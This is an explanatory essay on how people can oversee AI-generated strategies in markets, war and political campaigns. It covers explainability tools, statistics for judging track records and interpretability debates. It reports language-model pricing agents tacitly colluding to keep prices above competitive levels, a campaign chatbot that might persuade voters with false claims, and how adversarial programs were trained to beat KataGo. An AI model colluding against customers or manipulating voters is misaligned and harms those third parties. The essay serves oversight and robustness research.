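# Understanding and overseeing AI-generated strategies in markets, war and political campaigns

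## What AI-generated strategies are and why they are hard to follow

An AI-generated strategy is a way of acting that a computer system has worked out for a setting in which others will respond. Companies use such systems to set prices and trade. Armed forces use them to draft plans and propose targets, and political campaigns can use them to argue with voters. A person, such as a sales director, commander or campaign manager, is still responsible for the result but often cannot explain why the system produced that strategy.

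Pricing gives the clearest example. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two pricing agents in a simulated market, each acting for one firm and running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price, then saw the rival's price and their own sales and profit. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and they could not exchange messages. In this market, a product that costs 1 to make would sell for about 1.47 if each firm maximised its own single-round profit given the other's price (the competitive level), and for about 1.92 if a monopolist owned both firms. Across 42 runs, under two wordings of the instructions, the agents' prices ended above the competitive level, and under one wording profits came close to the monopolist's. Economists call it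 tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high like this without any agreement or communication. The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2.

In military planning, AI tools generate courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff gives a commander to compare and choose from. The U.S. Air Force has tested software that drafts these plans in a series of experiments called DASH. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment the tools took less than a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid in 97 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the people's plans. The Air Force runs the programme and reported these figures itself. Breaking Defense (2025) reported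 that in the previous round the software planned about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of its plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the third round with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. An officer considering a single plan needs to know whether that plan is faulty, which an average success rate cannot show.

A political campaign might instruct a chatbot to win support for its candidate. A voter writes that she worries about her rent, and the chatbot responds with an argument about housing. When she objects, it drops that argument and tries another. Nobody on the campaign staff chose that sequence, and once the chatbot has held thousands of conversations, nobody will have read most of them.

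### Three ways to produce a strategy

A strategy is a plan or rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, chosen with regard to how others will respond. For example, a seller's strategy might be "stay at 1.90 while the rival does, and drop to 1.50 for five periods if it cuts". Setting a price of 1.90 is a single move within that strategy. The distinction matters because an overseer, meaning any person or body charged with understanding, approving, auditing or stopping a strategy, normally sees only the moves.

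Some systems learn their strategy through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The system tries an action and receives a number called the reward, such as a profit or a 1 for a won game. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The goal is to increase the total reward over time, often written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, a learned function that maps each situation to an action.

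In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy. The network receives the situation as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds them up, applies a simple transformation and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs a score for every available action. The network learns through small adjustments to its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Designers specify the reward but leave the solution open. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason such systems can outdo experts in a field.

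Other systems add search to what they have learned. The standard example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes its two networks, a policy network that selects promising moves and a value network that predicts the winner from a given position. The policy network first learned from games between human experts, and then AlphaGo improved through reinforcement learning by playing against versions of itself. During a game, the program looks ahead along the most promising lines, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best prospects. This kind of search can leave a record that a person can inspect line by line, but the score at the end of each line comes from a network.

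A language model produces a strategy by writing it. The model first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, and further training then steers it towards answers that people find satisfactory. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and tends to improve it on complex tasks. In the set-up that Fish and colleagues used, the model had no memory of earlier calls, so the agent wrote down its "plans and insights" every period and the software fed them back to it in the next. Part of the strategy was therefore in plain English, but reading alone cannot show whether that text was a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what determined the price.

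### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind and tells the story as a triumph, recalls that the professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, he says, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The professional An Younggil, who annotated the game, praised Lee's reply to the move and thought that control passed back and forth several times before the endgame. The claim that move 37 decided the game therefore deserves some caution, but nobody disputes that good judges misread the move at the time.

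Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game, at 1 in 10,000. It gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which helped him beat AlphaGo. The figure measures how unusual a move is, not whether it is good. An overseer who learned from the second game to trust the machine's judgement over human judgement would have backed AlphaGo in the fourth game, which it lost.

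Unlike move 37, some of AlphaGo's other odd moves had a simple explanation. The program maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. Move 167, in the same game as move 37, looked like a blunder to commentators who were counting territory, but it made sense given that goal.

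Go also makes this sort of puzzle easier, since the game ends within hours and everyone can see who won. Andrulis and colleagues point out that a representative test of performance is often impossible for complex real-world strategies. A commander, for example, cannot fight the same battle a thousand times to see how a plan does on average.

### Four sources of difficulty

A system is opaque when its overseer cannot find out why it made a choice. AI-generated strategies are hard to understand for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

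AI-generated strategies are hard to follow partly because nobody has written down the reasons behind them. A trained policy is a table of weights, none of which carries a label such as "punish price cuts". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that after training, a person may not even know which parts of the program go back to human instructions and which the system picked up from data. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it, and they hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in principle and in practice. This is a strong claim, because the causes they list include mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, and that kind of opacity could shrink as methods improve.

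Watching the system from outside only partly fills the gap. Fish and colleagues note that price data show the path that play took but not the threats that kept it there. Suppose two agents hold a price of 1.90 for 300 periods because each would answer a price cut with a deeper one. The price data would show the same flat line if the agents had never tried another price, but a regulator would want to treat the two cases very differently.

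The system may also rely on concepts that people do not have. Human players judge a Go position with ideas such as influence and territory, which teachers have passed on for centuries, but nothing in AlphaGo's training forced its networks to use the same ideas. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) makes a similar point about war: advanced systems can work with rules of thumb that training has shaped for performance and not for human understanding. The paper also claims that the more creative a machine's judgement is, the less of it a commander will understand at first. This claim is only a plausible conjecture, because the evidence for it comes from a handful of games.

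The games also show that people can learn from AI-generated strategies. Andrulis and colleagues quote a leading player of the video game Dota 2 who, after losing to the program OpenAI Five, said that players now largely copied its style. Researchers have since tried to extract unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and teach them to grandmasters. People can sometimes learn the concepts they lack, then, but a commander may have only minutes to do so, not the months that players had to study the games.

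A justification can be too long for anyone to follow even if every step makes sense. If move 37 paid off a hundred moves later, a full defence of it would have to cover the replies Lee might have made along the way. With only two serious options at each move, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. A summary leaves out lines, and a flaw may be in one of them. For this reason, Andrulis and colleagues doubt that a simpler model could preserve a strategy beyond human ability. They add that even human-readable rules become incomprehensible once there are enough of them.

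The network itself is also too large to follow, since even a specialist who understands each operation in it cannot check billions of weights. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before any full review could finish. AI systems can also produce more output than people can review. In the second DASH experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An officer who spent one minute on each of one vendor's solutions would need more than 100 hours to review them all.

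Finally, a strategy's value depends on its opponents, who adapt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. In one set-up, a language model set a new price each period after reading the raw price history, including its rival's prices. It kept prices high when it played against a copy of itself. In another set-up, the model read a summary of past results and issued a spread of prices once every 25 periods. Two such sellers drove each other's prices down towards cost. Against conventional learning algorithms, the same set-up earned good profits because it undercut them while they were still learning. Most of that advantage vanished against algorithms that could make full use of the rival's prices.

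The effect also occurs outside language models. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a conventional rule that favours options whose payoff is still uncertain. On a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed, the same rule ended at 0.93 against a copy of itself and at 0.25 against PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. These are stylised contests between two sellers, and real markets are more complex, but there too an overseer who correctly understands how a system works cannot predict its effect on prices from that alone. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm has deployed the agent, as well as the prompt and the underlying model. An assessment that was correct at approval can also go out of date because a competitor changed its software.

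### Secrecy and lack of training

Secrecy and a lack of training are also often called opacity, although they have nothing to do with how the strategy came about. Developers disclose little about the data behind their commercial models, and sellers have their own reasons to keep quiet. Fish and colleagues cite a prominent law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might construe the disclosure as communication between competitors. The advice may be sound for the client, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine. In other cases, the person in charge lacks the training to understand a system that a specialist could explain. Wood and Rebera call this "technical illiteracy", a term they take from the scholar Jenna Burrell.

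Secrecy and lack of expertise have ordinary remedies. A contract, statute or court order can require disclosure, and a course or a new hire can supply the expertise. But a regulator who has all of a model's weights and employs the engineers who trained it still faces all the technical difficulties. In practice, these obstacles occur together. An officer using the Maven Smart System, software that U.S. forces use to combine sensor data and identify possible targets, may face secrecy, lack of training and an unreadable model in the same recommendation. It helps to identify which obstacles are present before paying for a remedy. A vendor who says that "nobody can explain these models" may be describing a limit of the science, or may not want to hand over the documentation.

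None of this relieves anyone of responsibility. Daniel Glad of the U.S. Department of Justice, quoted by Fish and colleagues, told antitrust lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Overseers therefore have to start work before the system does, by deciding what must be known before anyone uses its strategy. They then have to obtain an explanation suited to the kind of system and test whether that explanation is true. Whoever approves the strategy must have the time, information and authority to refuse it. Once the strategy is running, someone has to watch it and be able to stop it.

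## Deciding what must be known before a strategy is used

An overseer who has to approve an AI-generated strategy needs answers to five questions:

1. What does the strategy aim at?
2. What evidence does it rest on?
3. Under which conditions does it fail?
4. What does it do to third parties, such as customers or civilians?
5. Who can stop it, and how fast?

A vendor often responds with a record of good results, such as past profits, a win rate or a successful exercise. The overseer can learn from a long enough record whether the strategy did better than chance under the conditions of the time, but this answers only part of the question about evidence and little else.

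Developers measure success by the aim they chose, so good results cannot show that the aim was bad. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never considers whether civilians are nearby. It would have a better hit rate than a system that held fire when civilians were close, but a commander might have good reason to prefer the second system. The overseer therefore needs the reward or the instructions in writing, along with a list of what they leave out. The overseer also needs separate measurements of the effects on third parties. When the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices high, for example, the firms' accounts would have shown only a success.

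A system may also do well for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays very well until researchers tried it on images from outside the hospital, where its performance collapsed. The model had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. More tests on images from the same hospital would have made its record look better without revealing the problem.

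Past results cover only the conditions that arose. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes are possible, so they cannot restrict its use to avoid them. In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The error does no harm if a guard reviews the video before anyone acts, but if the same software controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, nobody can call it back. A person who is formally in charge may also be too slow to intervene, as in high-frequency trading, where computers trade faster than any human can react. A run of good results doesn't show whether the overseer can intervene in time, because nobody had a reason to try, so the overseer has to order a stop and time it.

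### How long a record has to be

Traders commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy that earns 8 percent a year more than the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 8 percent, has an annual ratio of 1. To judge whether luck could explain the result, a statistician computes the t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the average exceeds zero. The standard error of an average over T years is the standard deviation divided by √T, so

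t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √T.

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence against pure luck. A measured annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would welcome, reaches that threshold after about four years. But luck can also lower a strategy's results, so one whose true ratio is 1 has only an even chance of passing after four years. It needs nearly eight years of results to have an 80 percent chance.

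This assumes that the developer tested only one strategy. If a program generates 1,000 independent, worthless strategies and tests them on one year of data, their measured ratios will average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1, and the best will typically show a ratio of about 3.2. A client who sees only that strategy will think it outstanding. Even with ten years of data, the best worthless strategy would typically show a ratio of about 1. To allow for 1,000 attempts, the overseer would have to raise the required t from 2 to about 4, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would need about 16 years of data to reach it. The number of discarded strategies is therefore as important as the result, and only the developer knows it. Testing the strategy on data the developer never touched is an easier check, provided that nobody repeats the test until a strategy passes.

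The formula also assumes that past returns fairly represent how much future returns will vary. A strategy might gain 1 percent in most months but have a one-in-sixty chance each month of losing 70 percent. It would lose money on average, yet it would have a 45 percent chance of going four years without such a loss. If that happened, its measured Sharpe ratio would be enormous.

A campaign can run a proper experiment, which a trader usually cannot. It assigns voters at random to talk to its chatbot or not, then compares support for the candidate in the two groups, or arms. The difficulty is the size of the effect. Suppose that support stands at 50 percent and the campaign wants to detect a rise of half a point, enough to decide a close race. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 percent power). The number of people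 needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen error rate and power. With p₁ = 0.500 and p₂ = 0.505, n is about 157,000 per arm, or 314,000 people in total. Detecting a five-point effect would need only about 1,600 per arm. With 1,000 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference is more than ±4 points, so a campaign could not distinguish a half-point gain from no effect. Even in a very large experiment, the average effect doesn't show whether the chatbot won some voters over with false claims.

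In war there are no repeated trials, so results have to come from exercises, wargames and computer simulation. Suppose a plan succeeds in 7,000 of 10,000 simulated battles. The margin of error on that 70 percent is below one percentage point, but it applies only to the simulator. If the programmers assumed that the enemy would retreat after losing its radar, and the real enemy fights on, all 10,000 runs contain the same mistake. Exercises with real units are more realistic, but there are few of them. After 30 exercises without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10 percent. That figure holds only if the enemy in the exercises behaves like the real one, and a real enemy will look for the conditions under which the plan fails.

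### How a weak program beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an opponent looks for such conditions. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary program to play against it. The adversary trained against copies of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not read the weights. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

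The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues judge enough for it to play well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

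KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so no single rating of strength could have predicted these results. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning gave no warning either. For most of a typical game it stayed above 99 percent, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

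KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences, and all of them failed against newly trained adversaries.

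The researchers first tested versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on ring positions. One adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another found an unrelated weakness in an earlier version, which gave away two stones for no reason. Next, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The new adversary won only 4 percent at 4,096 positions per move, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 percent at 65,536. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and that program lost 78 percent of its games to a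 retrained adversary.

The attackers could play against an exact copy of their target as often as they liked, which a rival trader or an enemy staff may be unable to do. Even without such access, the adversary from the first study won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never met in training. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading could have dire consequences, though they tested only Go and acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

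Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that it has repaired a known flaw even though a slight variation of the attack still works. An overseer should ask who tried to beat the strategy, with what access and budget, and whether they tried again after the last repair.

### Whether to read, validate or handle an opaque system

Researchers disagree about what an overseer should do when nobody can explain how a system reaches its choices. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects such systems for high-stakes decisions and calls for models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weighted terms. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for such decisions.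 It notes that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error matters little, and that most developers never try to build a readable alternative. According to *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, resistance to black boxes is widespread in finance, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a U.S. bank regulator, has formalised it in guidelines on model risk.

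A readable pricing rule would let an overseer answer several questions at once. If it contained the line "drop to 1.50 for five periods if the rival cuts", a regulator would see the threat immediately. But *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that even models usually considered interpretable, such as decision trees, need explaining. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems are too complex for such models. Much therefore depends on whether a readable model can match the opaque one at the task in question, which an overseer can check by asking the developer to build one and compare the two. A readable model may well come close when setting the price of a single product, but nobody has built one that plays Go at KataGo's level.

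The case for accepting opaque systems that have passed thorough tests comes mainly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They also performed radical mastectomies because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it leads to avoidable deaths. Validation must be strict, however, so developers should name the exact task, as regulators do for a drug, test the system on data from several places, compare it with current practice, and keep checking it after release.

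Both camps can cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of validation answer that the network correctly predicted who would die given the care patients normally received, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. Critics reply that a doctor must still interpret the output, so patients may do better with a less accurate model that the doctor understands.

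Validation is more reliable in medicine than in markets, war or political campaigns, because competitors and enemies study the model and change their behaviour. In war, the trials that validation requires cannot be run at all.

Wood proposes treating the person in charge of an opaque military system like the handler of a combat dog. Handlers can't see into their dogs' minds, but they trust them because long experience has taught them when a dog is likely to misbehave. The future handler of an AI system would therefore take part in its training, see its data and errors, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether the system was safe to use and be responsible for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help to find faults and have a say in any retraining.

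Wood describes the limits of the analogy between dogs and machines. Networked systems can spread one error across many weapons. They fail because of bad data or electronic interference rather than fear, so a handler has to watch for different signs. A machine's mistake may also point to a defect throughout the system, whereas a dog's is often specific to the moment. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines, and Wood cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

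Wood's proposal is a sketch, and he offers no experiment in which handlers predicted failures better than other users did. KataGo gives some reason to doubt that they would. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before their program did. Wood partly answers this by insisting that handlers try to break the system, though they may need automated help. A handler's familiarity also goes out of date with each new version of the model, so a commander who relies on a handler's judgement should know which version the handler trained with.

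## Explaining a strategy learned by trial and error

A handler who has worked with a system for months may be able to predict what it will do without knowing why. Researchers have developed tools that try to explain why systems trained by reinforcement learning act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. An overseer should know which of these a tool covers, because a good explanation of one action may not help predict the next.

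A small example with invented figures makes the main tools easier to compare. Suppose a fund has an hour to sell 60,000 shares. Every five minutes, its trading agent sells 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 of them. The agent receives four numbers: the minutes left, the shares left, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the number of shares that buyers are bidding for. Its reward is the negative of the sum of three costs: the money lost when large sales push the price down, a charge on unsold shares for the risk that the price falls, and a penalty for any shares left after the hour. For the first 20 minutes, the agent sells 5,000 shares at a time. Then, with 40 minutes and 40,000 shares left, it sells 20,000 at once, and its supervisor asks why.

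### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input had the most effect on the network's output. The software changes one part of a situation, for example by blurring a patch of a video-game screen, and records how much the scores for the available actions change. It repeats this for every part and colours each one by the size of the change. When the input is four numbers, the supervisor gets a bar chart instead. If replacing the buyers' bids with their usual value sharply lowers the score for selling 20,000 shares, while changes to the other three numbers hardly matter, the chart has one tall bar, for the bids.

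The bar would look the same whether the agent had learned that large bids can absorb a large sale or that large bids tend to come just before the price falls. The supervisor might therefore conclude that the agent sold because there were plenty of buyers, even if it sold because it had learned to expect a fall.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from further runs. Other claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

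They then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to the other side, using a version of the game that let them rearrange the bricks. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighted area should have moved too, but it did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test.

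The experiment used one type of agent and does not prove that agents never aim at tunnels. But the supervisor can use its method in a simulator, replaying the same moment with bids for 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 shares to see how many the agent sells. This is safer than blurring or masking, which can produce inputs that never occur in the game or market, so the network's response to them may mean little.

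Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging an input's effect over all combinations of the others. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply it to game-playing agents. For input i among n inputs, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every set C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(C) is the policy's average output when only the inputs in C are known. For the trading agent, each value averages over eight sets. The result is a fairer measure of influence, but it still leaves open what the agent has learned from the input.

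### Surrogate decision trees

Developers can explain the whole policy by training a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network in a form people can read. The most common type is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree trained only on the network's own runs makes small mistakes that soon lead it to situations the network never reached, where it has no examples to imitate. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a procedure called VIPER to address this problem.

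VIPER needs the trained policy, a simulator and the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the total it expects if it follows its policy from the start. The procedure, which *MAVIPER* (2022) extends to several agents, has six steps:

1. Run the network's policy in the simulator and record the situations that arise. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
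2. Label each situation with the action the network would take in it.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which each situation has the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is what the worst possible action would cost.
5. Train a new decision tree on the sample.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

The weights focus the tree's few questions on situations where the choice of action matters most. Early in the hour, the trading agent's worst option might cost only $50 more than its best. With five minutes left and 20,000 shares unsold, selling nothing might cost $4,000 more than the best option, so that situation would appear 80 times as often in the sample.

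The supervisor might receive this tree: "Are fewer than 10 minutes left? If so, sell as much as possible. If not, are buyers bidding for more than 18,000 shares? If so, sell 20,000. Otherwise, sell 5,000." The supervisor can use it to explain the large sale and predict the next one. But suppose the network stops selling whenever the gap between buying and selling prices widens suddenly. If such jumps were rare in the simulator, the tree may not include a question about them, and the supervisor will expect sales that the network doesn't make.

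A larger tree would include more of these exceptions but would be harder to read. A tree with five questions on every path has 32 endings, and one with 15 has 32,768. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), software can always list the rules behind a deep VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through such a tree. These trees may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees did not perform as well as possible for their size.

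Developers usually report how often the tree and the network choose the same action, but this figure can mislead because it counts a fatal difference the same as a harmless one. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Qian and colleagues' tree matched one agent in 78.0 percent of situations but earned only 45.6 percent of its reward. Another surrogate, which used weighted formulas instead of a tree, matched the agent in 73.0 percent of situations and earned 198.4 percent of its reward. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the more important measure, which makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network. But an overseer wants to understand the network, and a surrogate that earns nearly twice as much is following a different strategy.

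The questions in a tree also have to mean something to the reader. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a neural network to reduce the screen to 16 numbers, then built the tree on those numbers. One path checks whether number 13 is at most 0.81, makes similar checks on numbers 7 and 11, and ends at "action 7". A reader can follow this path and still not know why the agent moved. To find out what such numbers stand for, researchers have to study the network's internals, for instance with concept vectors.

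### Reward decomposition

The trading agent's reward is the sum of three parts, so its developers can have it learn a separate Q-value for each:

Q(s, a) = Q_price(s, a) + Q_holding(s, a) + Q_leftover(s, a).

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but the supervisor can now see the gains and losses it predicted. The figures at the moment of the large sale might be as follows.

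| Expected cost from now on | Sell 20,000 | Sell 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the price down | $2,600 | $1,900 |
| Charge on unsold shares | $900 | $1,800 |
| Penalty for leftover shares | $100 | $400 |
| Total | $3,600 | $4,100 |

The agent accepted $700 more in price losses to save $900 in holding charges and $300 in penalties. This explanation is close to the one a human trader would give, and the supervisor can dispute it, for example by arguing that the holding charge is too high.

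However, the figures are the agent's predictions and may be wrong. If buyers in the training simulator never withdrew after a large sale, the agent will underestimate the loss from selling 20,000 shares. The table also contains only costs that the developers put into the reward, so no row will show whether the sale harms another of the fund's clients. Developers also decide how to divide the reward, and they could hide a conflict between two rows by merging them.

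### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. The software starts from the real situation and searches for the smallest change that alters the action. For example, the supervisor might learn that the agent would have sold only 5,000 shares if buyers had been bidding for fewer than 18,000. This explanation is easy to understand and to check in the simulator.

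The agent might also have sold only 5,000 if 50 minutes had been left instead of 40. Both statements can be true, but a supervisor who reads only the one about buyers will overlook the deadline. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the developers weigh ten minutes against 7,000 shares. The search may also return a combination of conditions that never occurs in a real market.

A contrastive explanation compares the agent's action with an alternative that the supervisor names. The simulator makes the agent take the alternative, lets it continue from there, and records the results. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares actions in a similar way, using average rewards over 1,000 simulated episodes. In the share sale, further costs over 1,000 simulated hours might average $3,700 after selling 20,000 shares and $4,050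 after selling 5,000. These averages would roughly confirm the agent's predictions, at least within the simulator.

Andrulis and colleagues consider contrastive explanations especially useful for experts who know their field but not AI. They also want simulation results to include an estimate of how well the model is likely to match the situation at hand. Without that estimate, the supervisor cannot tell whether the $350 difference would hold in the real market, where buyers may respond differently.

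### Summaries of selected episodes

Nobody can watch thousands of simulated hours, so some tools pick out a few moments to show. One of them, HIGHLIGHTS, rates each moment by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions. It then compiles short clips around the moments with the largest differences. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this difference equals VIPER's weight.

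The trading supervisor might receive five clips, all from the last ten minutes of the hour, when many shares are still unsold. They would show how the agent deals with the deadline but not why it sold 20,000 shares with 40 minutes left. The supervisor could also wrongly conclude that the agent always rushes to sell.

The agent's own estimates determine which episodes the summary includes, so a danger those estimates miss may never appear. KataGo's estimates gave little warning of its defeats, so a summary based on them could easily have left out the losing moves. The supervisor should therefore also ask for randomly chosen episodes and those with the worst results.

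### Whether people can tell what an agent is trying to do

An explanation is of little use if the supervisor misunderstands it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with agents whose goals the researchers had set. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

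The researchers recruited 100 English-speaking adults in North America and the UK through a crowdsourcing website. In each question, participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, then said which of the four goals the agent was pursuing and how confident they were. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the participant rated it "confident" or "very confident".

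| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's decisions from a similar position in training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

The video was clearly the best, but participants still got nearly half the questions wrong. Their accuracy with the video ranged from 69.3 percent for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5 percent for the agent that ate dots, which they often mistook for the ghost hunter.

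A single goal raised the average for expected rewards to 34.9 percent. When the agent was trying to die, participants identified its goal 50.5 percent of the time, probably because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. The average for the other three goals was about 30 percent. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network used.

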